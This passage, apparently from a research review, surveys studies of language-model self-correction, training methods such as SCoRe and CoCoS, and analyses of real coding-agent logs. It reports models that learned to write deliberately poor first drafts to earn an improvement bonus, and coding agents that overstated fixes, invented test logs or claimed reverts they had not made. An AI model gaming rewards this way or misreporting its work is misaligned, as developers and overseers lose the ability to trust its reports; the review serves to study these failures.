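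Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, based on a count of sentences that begin with words such as "Wait", "But" and "However". In five collections of ordinary instruction data, only about 5–10% of replies contained one. Two large collections generated by reasoning models had medians of 30 and 170 per reply. Models trained mostly on polished replies would have had few examples of a writer stopping to correct a mistake. Reasoning models, which had been trained to reach right answers by trial and error, had small or even negative blind spots. Qwen3 14B, which can run with its reasoning mode on or off, averaged 12% correct with the mode off, 88% with it off and "Wait" appended, and 84% with it on.

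The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. Tsui did not train matched models with and without examples of self-correction, and reasoning models differ from the others in more than their use of "Wait". *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) offers a different explanation, a mathematical theory based on how an error's influence carries forward through a model's attention as it generates text.

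In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) asked for a check every time, which removed one of the differences between Tsui's two conditions. They planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and told the model to check its work and identify any wrong intermediate result. In some conditions they also repeated the claim word for word as a user message, a tool's output or a note in the system's memory. The table shows how often the model explicitly rejected the claim, on at most 30 mathematics problems per model.

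| Model | Claim only in own reasoning | Also in a user message | Also in a memory note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 60% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 17% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 90% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 93% | 93% |
| Qwen3 30B (reasoning) | 53% | 50% | 83% |
| gpt-oss 20B (reasoning) | 77% | 93% | 93% |

Repeating the claim also draws attention to it, so the researchers ran controls on Qwen2.5 72B. Adding a second copy inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate by 6.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Putting the extra copy in plain brackets or tags, without attributing it to anyone, raised the rate by 17 to 23 points, compared with 53 points for the memory note, so some of the memory note's gain came from setting the claim apart from the surrounding text. Warning the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors did not help and may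 have made things worse, since the rate fell to 3.3%.

These rates measure only how often the model named the error. Models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the false claim, so a user would see a correct result with a faulty step still above it. The new labels made no significant difference to the final answers. In a separate test, the label did affect them. On problems that Qwen2.5 72B had previously solved, its final answer adopted a false claim 83.3% of the time when the claim was planted in its own reasoning, and at most 3.3% of the time when the same claim came from an outside source. The two tests selected their problems differently, which may explain the discrepancy.

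The reasoning models had less room for improvement, and DeepSeek-R1 rejected the claim in every trial under every condition. Before adding the audit instruction, Chen, Su and colleagues also selected problems on which the model had failed to flag the error, so none of the rates describe ordinary use.

The effect of a label can also disappear when the wording around it changes. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) placed wrong hints in either the user's turn or the model's own. Four recent open models adopted 24.2% of the user's hints and 14.5% of their own, the opposite of what a preference for their own claims would predict. In a smaller comparison with identical wording in both turns, the pooled difference was zero. Qwen3.5 adopted the user's hints more often by 7 percentage points, and Nemotron adopted its own more often by the same margin, but with 100 questions per model,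 both differences could be due to chance.

### Accepting a ready-made correction

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, used faults from drafts that the models had actually written and gave them the repair, a combination that none of the studies above used. Four models wrote texts under rules such as "use only capital letters" or "include this word". When a draft broke a rule, the researchers found a small edit that a checking program confirmed would fix the problem without breaking another rule. The model that had written the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, and a model from a different family judged the same edit in a new conversation.

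Over 85 drafts, the writers rejected 15.3% of the valid edits and the outsiders rejected 20.4%. The difference, writers minus outsiders, was −5.1 points, with a 95% interval from −12.9 to +2.7. There is therefore no sign that writers defended their own drafts, though a small effect in either direction remains possible. The outsiders were also an inconsistent baseline, since their rejection rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6% depending on whose drafts they judged, while the writers' rates were between 13.7% and 17.5% for all four models.

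Writers rejected a fix in 39 cases. In 38 of them, the writer's stated reason was a fault in the edit, and in the other it said it preferred the original. One writer objected that adding a required name would spoil a limerick's rhyme scheme. This may well have been true, since the program checked only the listed rules. The reason a model gives afterward may not be what caused its decision, but the low rejection rate does not depend on the reasons given.

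Guey and Bougault tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B. They chose weaker models because stronger ones rarely broke the rules. They did not test qualities such as argument or style, where a model has more room to prefer its own version.

### Other models' drafts

In one comparison from the word-count study, models had to write the corrections themselves. Haitong Jiang and colleagues took 240 exact-length tasks and had Llama 3.1 8B revise its own first drafts and those of three other models. Each of the other models revised its own drafts and Llama's. The table shows success within eight revisions, first for all drafts and then excluding those that already met every requirement.

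| Reviser | Own drafts | Others' drafts | Own drafts, faulty only | Others' drafts, faulty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2% | 81.2–85.4% | 74.7% | 81.2–85.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 15.8% | 17.1% | 13.7% | 11.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25.4% | 33.8% | 25.4% | 29.3% |
| GLM-4 9B | 8.3% | 12.9% | 8.3% | 7.1% |

Over all drafts, every model did better revising other models' drafts than its own, as the authorship hypothesis predicts. But 15 of Llama's drafts needed no revision, so the other three models could succeed on them without fixing anything. When such drafts are excluded, Qwen and GLM did slightly better on their own.

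The remaining differences may arise because some faulty drafts are harder to fix than others. For example, one may be two words too long, while another is fifty words short and missing a required phrase. If Qwen's faulty drafts were easier to fix than Llama's, both models should do better on Qwen's, and both did. The same holds for GLM's drafts. Only the results for the pairing with Gemma are better explained by authorship, because each model did better on the other's faulty drafts. None of the differences between sources of drafts was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

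Which model did the revising mattered far more. Llama's success rate was 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points higher than the other models' when they all started from identical drafts. This suggests that the weaker revisers failed mainly because they were unable to make the corrections, rather than because the drafts were their own, if inability includes failing to make an edit when the feedback gives the exact number of words to add or remove.

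### What the designs can separate

Experiments can separate the effect of authorship from a tendency to copy earlier text by keeping an answer in the context and changing only who is credited with it. Kumaran and colleagues found a large effect of authorship this way, but on questions with two possible answers. Guey and Bougault offered models a ready-made edit, so the models did not have to be able to write a correction themselves, and found no effect of authorship. The two results are compatible, because a model may favour its own answer when the only evidence against it is another model's opinion, and still accept a specific correction that it can check against the task.

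The effects of authorship and confidence are harder to separate when the revision is longer than a single choice. The outsiders in Guey and Bougault's experiment had not written the drafts, but they would also have assigned different probabilities to the wording, so the comparison changed both authorship and confidence. The fixed-draft comparison has the same problem and is also confounded by draft difficulty. *Feedback Friction* cannot separate any of the three hypotheses, because its models always revised their own answers and never received the solution.

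A cleaner experiment would give one model the same faulty document and the same valid critique twice, once with the document labelled as its own work and once as another writer's. Supplying the correct content in half the cases would show how much of the failure came from being unable to produce it. Recording the probability the model assigned to the faulty passage beforehand would help test whether confidence affects revision. None of the experiments in this section did all of this, and none included the strongest models of late 2026.

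## Training studies: how models learn to leave the draft alone

A model that returns its draft unchanged may be doing what its training rewarded. Most of the training methods below score the final answer, and the model often has to revise without knowing whether its draft was right. Copying the draft can then score higher on average than revising it, if revision would spoil more correct drafts than it would fix wrong ones.

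### When copying earns more than revising

Suppose 60% of a model's first answers are right. When it revises, it repairs 20% of the wrong answers and breaks 15% of the right ones. The repairs add 8 points (20% of 40) and the breakages subtract 9 (15% of 60), so revising lowers its accuracy to 59%. A model that copies every first answer stays at 60%, so training that rewards final correctness will favour copying.

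In general, revising pays when

(1 − *p*) × *r* > *p* × *b*

where *p* is the share of first answers that are right, *r* is the share of wrong answers the model repairs, and *b* is the share of right answers it breaks. With the numbers above, the repair rate has to exceed 22.5%.

| First answers right | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers broken | Accuracy after revising | Accuracy after copying |
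|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 15% | 59% | 60% |
| 60% | 30% | 15% | 63% | 60% |
| 80% | 30% | 15% | 74% | 80% |
| 0% | 20% | – | 20% | 0% |

Raising the repair rate to 30% reverses the result. In the third row it reverses again, although the model's skill at revising is unchanged, because better first answers leave fewer errors to repair and more correct answers to break. Training usually improves first answers, so it can also increase the incentive to copy them.

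In the last row, the model has received a valid critique, and copying the draft earns no reward. The risk is that a model learns to copy where copying is rewarded and keeps copying after a valid critique.

Measured results can be worse than those in the invented example. Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and then told it that there might be an error in its solution. It got 52.6% right at first and 41.4% after revising. It had corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of all the problems and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 15.8%, so it would have scored 11.2 percentage points higher by repeating every first answer.

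### Fine-tuning on examples of revision

Fine-tuning on successful repairs should avoid this, because every example turns a wrong answer into a right one. Kumar and colleagues tried two versions. In STaR, the model wrote two attempts at each problem, and the researchers kept only the pairs in which it corrected itself. In Pair-SFT, they matched a wrong answer with a separately written right answer to the same problem. They also tried adding pairs in which both answers were right, to discourage the model from breaking good answers.

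| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with right-to-right pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two columns are shares of all problems. None of the methods corrected many more wrong answers than the untrained model did. Where the second answers improved, it was because the model changed fewer correct first answers to wrong ones. In the bottom row, no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

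The edit-distance ratios also show that the fine-tuned models often made no edits at all, while the original model sometimes rewrote large parts of its answer. The plain STaR model must have edited at least a quarter of its answers, because that many changed from right to wrong or the reverse, but a small edit is enough to do that.

The Pair-SFT model had another problem besides copying. During training, Kumar and colleagues tested it on a fixed set of old first answers and on the new first answers it was writing itself. It got better at correcting the old answers, but its correction rate on its own answers fell, because it had learned to repair an earlier model's mistakes and was now making different ones.

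*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found the same copying in a model trained to edit ordinary prose, code and advice. The researchers paid some people to critique model answers and others to edit the answers accordingly, then fine-tuned a model on the edits. None of the human edits was an unchanged copy, yet the trained model returned the original answer in what they call a substantial fraction of cases.

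Their tentative explanation is that fine-tuning scores each token separately, and a human edit keeps most of the draft. Suppose an editor keeps 290 of 300 tokens and replaces 10. The penalty for each token is minus its log-probability. If the model starts by giving each kept token a probability of 0.5, the penalties on those tokens total 201 nats, and learning to copy with a probability of 0.99 cuts that to about 3. If it starts by giving each replacement a probability of 0.05, the penalties on all ten total only 30 nats. Learning to copy therefore reduces the total penalty more than six times as much as learning the edit could, and it is also far easier. The penalty on the replacements remains, but the model can do well for a long time without learning how they relate to the critique.

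A model can learn to repeat its draft even when its training contains no revisions. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ReCoder*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to write code that reproduces a picture of a chart. After its first attempt, the model receives the chart its code produced, or an error message, with an instruction to continue modifying the code. It repeated its code 10.9% of the time before fine-tuning and 81.5% of the time after fine-tuning on 160,000 single-turn examples, each a picture with the correct code.

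A second round of fine-tuning on 7,000 two-turn conversations brought the rate of copying down to 2.3%. But where both versions of the code ran, the revised charts were slightly worse on average, and the average change in score went from −0.10 points to −0.54.

### Reinforcement learning and SCoRe

Reinforcement learning lets the model practise on its own mistakes, which addresses the mismatch that hurt Pair-SFT, but it doesn't stop the model from copying its first answer. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second answer, both answers improved but the gap between them stayed the same, and the model soon rarely changed its answer on the second attempt.

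A model can do equally well on the training problems by learning to improve its first answer or by learning to get the first answer right and then leave it alone. Only learning to improve helps when the model's first answer to a new problem is wrong, but the reward does not distinguish between the two policies.

Their remedy, SCoRe, published in 2024, has two stages. Stage I rewards the model only for its second answer, while a strong penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Since the first answers can't get much better, the model has to earn its reward by revising.

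Stage II rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = α × (score of second answer − score of first answer)

Each score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is ideally above 1. If α is 2, the reward for the second answer is 3 when it corrects a wrong first answer, 1 when both answers are right, 0 when both are wrong, and −2 when it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

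The bonus alone doesn't make revising worthwhile, because it triples both the reward for a repair and the penalty for a breakage. In the opening example, revising still needs a repair rate of 22.5% to match copying. At the original rates, copying would average 0.60 and revising 0.57, a wider gap than before. The bonus does change how much the second answer counts relative to the first, which matters because the same parameters produce both. Stage I is meant to raise the repair rate itself.

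The tests that removed one component at a time fit this reading. With the full method, accuracy on MATH rose 4.4 points from the first answer to the second. Without the bonus the gain was 2.6 points, and without Stage I it was 2.2. Training on single answers alone gave the highest first-answer accuracy, 61.8%, but accuracy fell 2.4 points on revision.

| | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
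|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, original model | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| HumanEval, original model | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

The paper's main result on MATH is a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4. Of that improvement, 14.4 points come from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from repairing more wrong answers. The share of wrong answers that the model repaired rose from about 10% to 14.5%, so about six in seven still stayed wrong. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, most of the improvement came from repairs, and the share of wrong programs repaired rose from about 17% to 32%.

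Those numbers are modest for a method designed to teach correction, but the task was hard because the prompt didn't indicate whether the answer was wrong or where any error was. The models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.0 Pro, are also long out of date.

### Small models that barely revise

SCoRe needs a model that sometimes writes a different second answer, because otherwise the reward has nothing to reinforce. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, found that small models may not meet that condition. Qwen2.5-1.5B had made minimal changes (an edit-distance ratio of at most 0.05) in 93% of the cases where its second program was wrong, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

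These second programs all failed their tests, so none of the small edits was a complete fix. Nearly all of Qwen's failures had also been wrong before revision, since it broke only 0.6% of programs when revising. The 93% is therefore close to a direct measure of how often Qwen, revising without a critique, returned wrong drafts almost unchanged.

When Cho and colleagues ran SCoRe's first stage on this model, training collapsed and the reward fell to zero. They suspect that the penalty on changing the first answer caused the collapse. If the two answers are nearly the same text, a penalty that holds the first in place also holds the second, while the reward pushes the second to change. To test this, they fine-tuned a copy of Qwen on its own first answers paired with Gemini's second answers, so that its two answers would differ. This copy trained without collapsing, and so did the original model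 once they removed the penalty. These results are decent evidence for their explanation, but the fine-tuned copy had also seen a great deal of the task, which may have helped prevent the collapse.

Their alternative, CoCoS, drops the penalty and scores the two answers together:

reward = (*r*₂ − *r*₁) + γ × *r*₁

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the shares of tests that the first and second programs pass. With γ at 0, only the improvement counts, and the model learned to write bad first programs that left room to improve. With γ at 1, only the second program counts, and the model failed to learn self-correction. The same reward led to copying in Kumar and colleagues' experiments. Cho and colleagues settled on a γ of 0.5.

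At that value, a repair earns 1 and an answer that was right from the start earns 0.5, so in principle a model can still earn more by failing first. In practice, the first answers did not get worse. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-1.5B on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, alongside those of methods that rely on fine-tuning.

| Method | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
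|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on one- and two-turn examples | 44.2% | 44.4% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Separate corrector model | 43.8% | 48.8% | 11.2% | 6.2% |
| ReVISE, which learns when to revise | 34.6% | 41.2% | 11.3% | 4.9% |
| CoCoS | 45.0% | 54.2% | 11.0% | 1.8% |

CoCoS is the most accurate because it leaves more correct programs alone, but it repairs no more wrong programs than the separate corrector or ReVISE. CoCoS and the separate corrector each repaired around a fifth of the wrong programs, so the corrector would have been about as useful to someone who already knew the program was wrong.

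A reward can only strengthen corrections that the model already produces sometimes. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar limit in Korean, where reinforcement learning did not produce self-correction in models with weak Korean reasoning.

### Changing what the reward compares

Tang and colleagues saw the copying problem again when they moved from fine-tuning to reinforcement learning. They explain it with the same reasoning as the opening calculation: their model's revisions made working charts worse on average, so changing a draft had a negative expected gain, and training encouraged the model to repeat itself.

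They compared several training setups. The scores, out of 100, measure how well the chart's text, colours, type and layout match the original.

| Training set-up | First score | Second score | Charts improved | Charts made worse | Code repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward the second chart | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4% | 2.6% | 46.9% |
| The same, with a bonus for improvement | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
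| Half the training on first attempts, half on revisions | 82.7 | 83.4 | 2.7% | 1.6% | 63.0% |
| Compare revisions of one shared draft | 79.8 | 82.6 | 14.4% | 8.4% | 16.8% |
| Shared draft, then reward the second chart | 83.7 | 86.0 | 12.1% | 8.2% | 21.6% |

The final charts in the second row were hardly better than those in the first. The model in the second row had learned to write terrible first drafts, so it almost never repeated itself and nearly always did better the second time. That is why it scores very well by the last column and by the share of charts improved.

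The shared draft worked better. This kind of reinforcement learning produces a group of answers and strengthens those that score above the group's average. In the first row, each answer in the group has its own first draft, so a model that happens to write a good draft and copies it scores above average, and training strengthens the copying as well as the draft. When all eight revisions start from the same draft, training strengthens a copy only if it scores higher than the other revisions.

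Tang and colleagues' finished model used the set-up in the last row of the table, with an extra reward from a model that judged how the charts looked. It repeated its code 2.2% of the time, a tenfold drop, but it improved 7.3% of the charts by the same score, fewer than the 12.1% in the table, and made 4.5% worse. Most of its revisions changed the code without changing the score. The prompt asked for changes whether or not a chart needed them, so some of these charts may have had nothing left to fix.

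Another approach asks for a revision only when the answer is wrong, the case in the last row of the opening table. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, first examined models trained by reinforcement learning on single answers, the usual method for mathematics. When one such model failed a problem five times in a row, it gave the same answer all five times in about 70% of cases. Across several published models, this training lowered the share of distinct answers, from 78.0% to 65.7% in a model with 32 billion parameters and from 38.0% to 15.4% in one with 1.5 billion.

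Liu and colleagues attribute this to the way training concentrates probability. If a model ignores the feedback, its second answer is another draw from the same distribution, and the chance that the two draws match is the sum of the squared probabilities. If two answers each have a probability of 50%, the chance of a match is 50%. If one has 90% and the other 10%, it is 82%. A model can therefore become more repetitive by becoming surer of its answers, even if nothing in its training favoured copying.

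Their remedy adds "try again" after each wrong answer during training and stops at the first right one. The reward shrinks with each extra attempt, and repeated answers receive a penalty. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 88.5% of its mathematics problems within five attempts, compared with 79.7% after single-answer training. The share of non-repeated answers rose from 80% to over 90% during training. The models were small, and "try again" contains no information about the error, so the result is more about persistence than about using a critique.

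### Training on revisions made from critiques

Work on learning from written critiques began by testing whether models could use them at all. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) gave models a sentence containing up to ten offensive words and an instruction to remove up to three particular ones. The output had to match the target sentence exactly. In the follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), the smallest GPT-3 model did this 1.2% of the time, compared with 1.7% at about a billion parameters, 8.2% at 6.7 billion and 38.5% at 175 billion.

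They concluded that only the largest models made much use of feedback. But scoring required an exact match, so a model that removed the right words but altered a comma would have failed. Leading models can now easily delete three named words.

The researchers used the largest model to improve summaries of Reddit posts. The model wrote several revisions of each summary based on a person's critique, and a selection step picked one. The researchers then fine-tuned a model to write summaries like the chosen ones. The selection step therefore determines whether the training set contains real repairs or rewordings.

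The 2022 study generated 20 revisions and used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to choose the one closest to the critique. This suits a critique that describes the missing content, but it also favours revisions that repeat the critique's wording. The method did no better than random choice on the more varied critiques collected for the 2023 study, where human readers preferred its choice to a random one 48.3% of the time.

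The 2023 study instead asked a model whether each of five revisions incorporated the feedback, and selected the one that received the most confident "yes". Readers preferred that revision to a random one 56.0% of the time. Picking the longest revision did better, at 65.0%, so readers' preference for a revision is weak evidence that it used the critique. Checking whether a revision addressed the critique's most important point was a more useful test.

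| Revision | Dealt with the most important point |
|---|---|
| Without the critique | 30.8% |
| With the critique, chosen at random | 49.6% |
| With the critique, chosen by the model | 57.4% |

Even after selection, more than four revisions in ten missed the main point. This did limited damage because the fine-tuning data contained only the post and the chosen summary, without the draft or the critique. A poor revision in that training set is a mediocre summary, but if the context also includes the draft and the critique, the same revision trains the model to ignore critiques.

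Later methods keep the critique in the context. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, says this lets models learn how a critique maps to a correction, but warns that they may also learn to follow wrong critiques. Keeping the critique also makes the quality of the revisions matter more, so filters have become more specific.

Wang and colleagues dropped critiques that called a response perfectly helpful, since they gave the editor nothing to act on. They also dropped critiques that the editor seemed to have ignored, which they detected by having a model compare each critique with the editor's own summary of the changes. This check used the summary and not the edit itself, so a critique would be kept even if the editor claimed a fix without making it.

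Some editors had disregarded the critiques and changed whatever they thought needed changing. Wang and colleagues used these edits in a second training set, which pairs each good edit with a bad one so that a model could learn to prefer the good edit. Half of the bad edits ignored the feedback, and the other half are unchanged copies of the draft. This addresses the weakness of ordinary fine-tuning, which never shows the model that a copy is wrong.

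Tang and colleagues could use a simpler filter because their task has a score. They kept a two-turn example only if the second chart scored at least 0.02 higher than the first on a scale from 0 to 1, which they found was enough for a visible improvement. This removes copies and most cosmetic edits. It wouldn't work as well for prose, where a general quality score can rise even if the flagged fault remains.

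Kumar and colleagues' right-to-right pairs, in which the draft was already correct, are the closest thing here to a direct test of how much harm unfiltered revisions do. Adding them to Pair-SFT removed every correction the model had been making. The examples were sound, but the model overgeneralized from them. Rewordings of wrong drafts would presumably be worse, since they would teach the model to leave errors in place.

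### More attempts, same success rate

Training can also teach a model to sound as though it is correcting itself. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) pushed models off topic by adding a fixed signal to the models' internal activity at every token. One model, asked how to calculate a probability, began describing standing and sitting positions. Occasionally a model stopped, wrote something like "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to the question.

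To see whether training could produce this, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write examples that start off topic, admit the mistake and then answer properly. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on mixtures in which these examples made up 10% to 90% of the data. Only the correction counted towards the training loss, so the model did not learn to wander off topic. They then adjusted the signal's strength for each trained version so that first attempts were about equally bad.

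The more of these examples the training contained, the more often the model interrupted itself, announced a correction and started again, but the share of restarts that improved on the first attempt stayed flat. The training still helped somewhat, because more attempts at the same success rate produce more successes overall.

An instruction had much the same effect on the larger Llama 3.3 70B. Telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed it was going off topic raised the share of responses with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%. About half of the restarts helped in either case.

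McKenzie and colleagues raise another possible cause of the flat success rate, which is that the signal stayed on while the model was trying to recover. When they gave the 70B model the same off-topic openings with the signal switched off, about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% with it on. The 8B model may therefore have learned more than it could show with the signal on. The study also tested only one training recipe, and nobody had criticised the model's answer, so the result applies to revision only by analogy.

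Reasoning models show a similar pattern without any interference. *First Try Matters* (2025) examines what these models write after reaching a first candidate answer, and calls reflections "confirmatory" if they leave that answer unchanged, whether it is right or wrong. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, the opposite of what one would want if reflection were meant to catch mistakes.

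## Fixes reported in real coding sessions and what the records show

Most of the studies so far used tasks that researchers had chosen, often with faults they had planted. Logs of ordinary programming work show what happens when developers use coding agents on their own projects. These logs are good evidence on false claims because they contain the agent's report and much of the material for checking it: the developer's request, the agent's edits and commands, and any test output. For example, if the agent reports that seven parts of a program now have a tooltip, a researcher can look for all seven.

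In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 real sessions with coding agents from public projects on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The developers had chosen to install a tool that logs each session and links it to the code they finally saved. About 69% of the data comes from one agent, Claude Code. Developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns.

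The logs don't preserve the running program, and sessions that developers abandoned may never have been made public. Developers who agree to publish their sessions are early adopters, and their habits may differ from those of programmers at a company.

### Complaints about false reports

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. Of these sessions, 5,785 came from SWE-chat and the rest from developers who had published their chat histories with the tool SpecStory.

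GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because an objection in the eighth message may only make sense alongside an instruction in the third. It wrote a record of each episode, with quotations. In a second pass, the same model checked whether the quotations supported each record, and it kept 16,118 of the 29,896 records. Two people then checked 200 of those it kept and found 93% of them genuine.

In 22.58% of the episodes, about 3,640, the agent misreported its own work. Only breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%) were more common. An episode could have more than one label. In one example, a developer asked an agent to verify again, item by item, that a task was finished and the feature worked. The agent reported that all ten items were in place, but when the developer tried the feature, it gave an error because the database lacked a column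 the feature needed.

The second pass probably removed some claims that really were false. Many agents display their edits and commands outside the chat, so a log may contain the reply "I've updated the file" but no trace of the update. The first pass sometimes treated such a reply as a false claim, and the second discarded these records because the agent might have done the work out of view. They made up 35.68% of the discarded records, or about 4,900, which is more than all the self-reporting episodes that Tang and colleagues kept. The logs don't contain enough information to tell how many of these claims were false.

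The method also depends on the developer objecting in the chat. It misses cases where the developer believes a false claim that "all tests pass", or notices it and repairs the code without comment. The 22.58% is therefore the share of complaints that concern reporting, and it doesn't show how often reports are false.

Self-reporting problems made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but episodes of all kinds became less frequent per message. For example, if complaints fell from 10 to 6 per 100 messages, and those about false reports fell from 2 to 1.5, false reports would rise from 20% to 25% of complaints while becoming rarer.

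Part of the rise may also come from command-line sessions becoming more common over the period. Self-reporting problems were more common in agents run from the command line (26.66% of episodes) than in those built into a code editor (20.36%). The rate still rose within each group, but neither rise was statistically significant.

Public bug reports are another source of complaints, though they over-represent serious failures. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) started with 16,586 reports about coding models and confirmed 547 incidents of harm during ordinary use. In 86 of them, the agent claimed to have done or investigated something without evidence that it had. In 53, it produced false evidence, such as an invented test log.

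One of these incidents is a false claim of a fix in the strict sense, made in reply to a valid critique. A developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code without modifying existing code, but it changed a configuration file. When the developer pointed this out, the agent said it had reverted the file and that a comparison with the old version showed no changes. According to the developer, the changes were still there. The session logs are better evidence because a bug report usually gives only the user's account of what the agent did.

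### What the disputed claims were about

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, reviewed the logs behind 1,221 of the self-reporting labels that Tang and colleagues had assigned. They kept a case only if the developer had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted it was wrong or corrected it. This left 395 claims. The logs for 56 of these didn't contain enough information to establish what had gone wrong, so the analysis covers the other 339.

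They call a claim "unfaithful" if the records contradict it or if it goes further than the records support. This category is broader than false claims of a fix, because an unsupported claim may be true and a report can be wrong about something other than a fix.

| Category and subtype | Claims | Share of 339 |
|---|---|---|
| **Overstated success** | **235** | **69.3%** |
| Part of the required work is missing or wrong | 110 | 32.4% |
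| The code fails under a condition it was supposed to handle | 71 | 20.9% |
| A real edit or check is taken as proof of a further result | 56 | 16.5% |
| **Misreported observations** | **45** | **13.3%** |
| Wrong result of a check | 21 | 6.2% |
| Wrong account of an action | 13 | 3.8% |
| Wrong number | 11 | 3.2% |
| **Faulty technical explanations** | **42** | **12.4%** |
| Unproven cause stated as fact | 25 | 7.4% |
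| Incorrect technical rule | 17 | 5.0% |
| **Misattributed evidence** | **28** | **8.3%** |
| Work credited to the wrong part of the program | 13 | 3.8% |
| Work credited to the wrong version | 12 | 3.5% |
| Information credited to the wrong source | 3 | 0.9% |

(Some claims have more than one label, so the rows add up to more than the total.)

Agents overstated what their work had achieved far more often than they claimed to have edited a file they never touched. Nearly all the overstatements that Yang and colleagues describe involve a real edit, and several also involve passing tests, though they don't report how many claims had a real edit behind them. Claims of an edit that never happened fall under "wrong account of an action", which made up only 3.8% of the total and also includes other mistakes, such as a wrong account of when something happened.

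The boundary between the categories isn't sharp. In one case, a developer wanted a drop-down list for choosing a domain. The agent changed one form and, after the build passed, reported that all changes were in place. But the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used plain text boxes. Yang and colleagues count this as incomplete work, but a developer looking at those controls would find that the agent never made the edit. The 3.8% is therefore too low an estimate of how often a promised edit was missing.

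These results suggest that checking whether the files changed would catch few of the false claims that users dispute. Most of the disputed cases look like failed repairs that the model falsely reported as successful.

### A database repair and a tooltip

In the paper's opening example, a developer reported errors about missing database tables. The agent changed the right part of the program, adding calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables when the server started. It reported that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program looked for them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors.

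The agent looked at the routine itself only after the developer objected. The routine split the table-creating commands into chunks and discarded any that began with a comment. Every chunk did, so the routine created no tables.

The agent did make the edit, and it was relevant because the server needs to create the tables before using them. A reviewer who read only the new lines would have found the calls at the locations given in the report. Someone had to read the older routine, or run the server and check whether the tables existed, to find the fault. The agent had inferred the result from the edit, so this claim is one of the 56 in which an agent treats a real step as proof of a further result.

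The tooltip case is different because the edit itself was missing. The agent reported "7 locations updated" with a tooltip, a small box of explanatory text that appears when the user points at something. One of the seven was a button on a chart. The agent had created a shared tooltip component and imported it into the chart's file, along with the explanatory text, but had not put the tooltip on the button. The button's code still contained only an icon and a label, so a user pointing at it would have seen nothing new.

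A quick check could have missed this, because the chart's file had changed, the word "tooltip" appeared in it, and the component existed. But a search for uses of the component found only the import. Yang and colleagues note that the right correction would be to flag the button and keep the rest of the claim, because withdrawing the whole claim would hide real progress.

*PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) applied a similar search to ten fixes that agents had reported in a working system. It checked whether the code named in each claim existed and whether the program called it. Four of the ten claims failed, two of them because they gave the wrong location for the fix. Ten claims from one system are far too few to estimate a general rate. The check is easy to run and would probably have caught the tooltip case, but the database repair would have passed because the program did call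 the routine.

### How often reports contain an unfaithful claim

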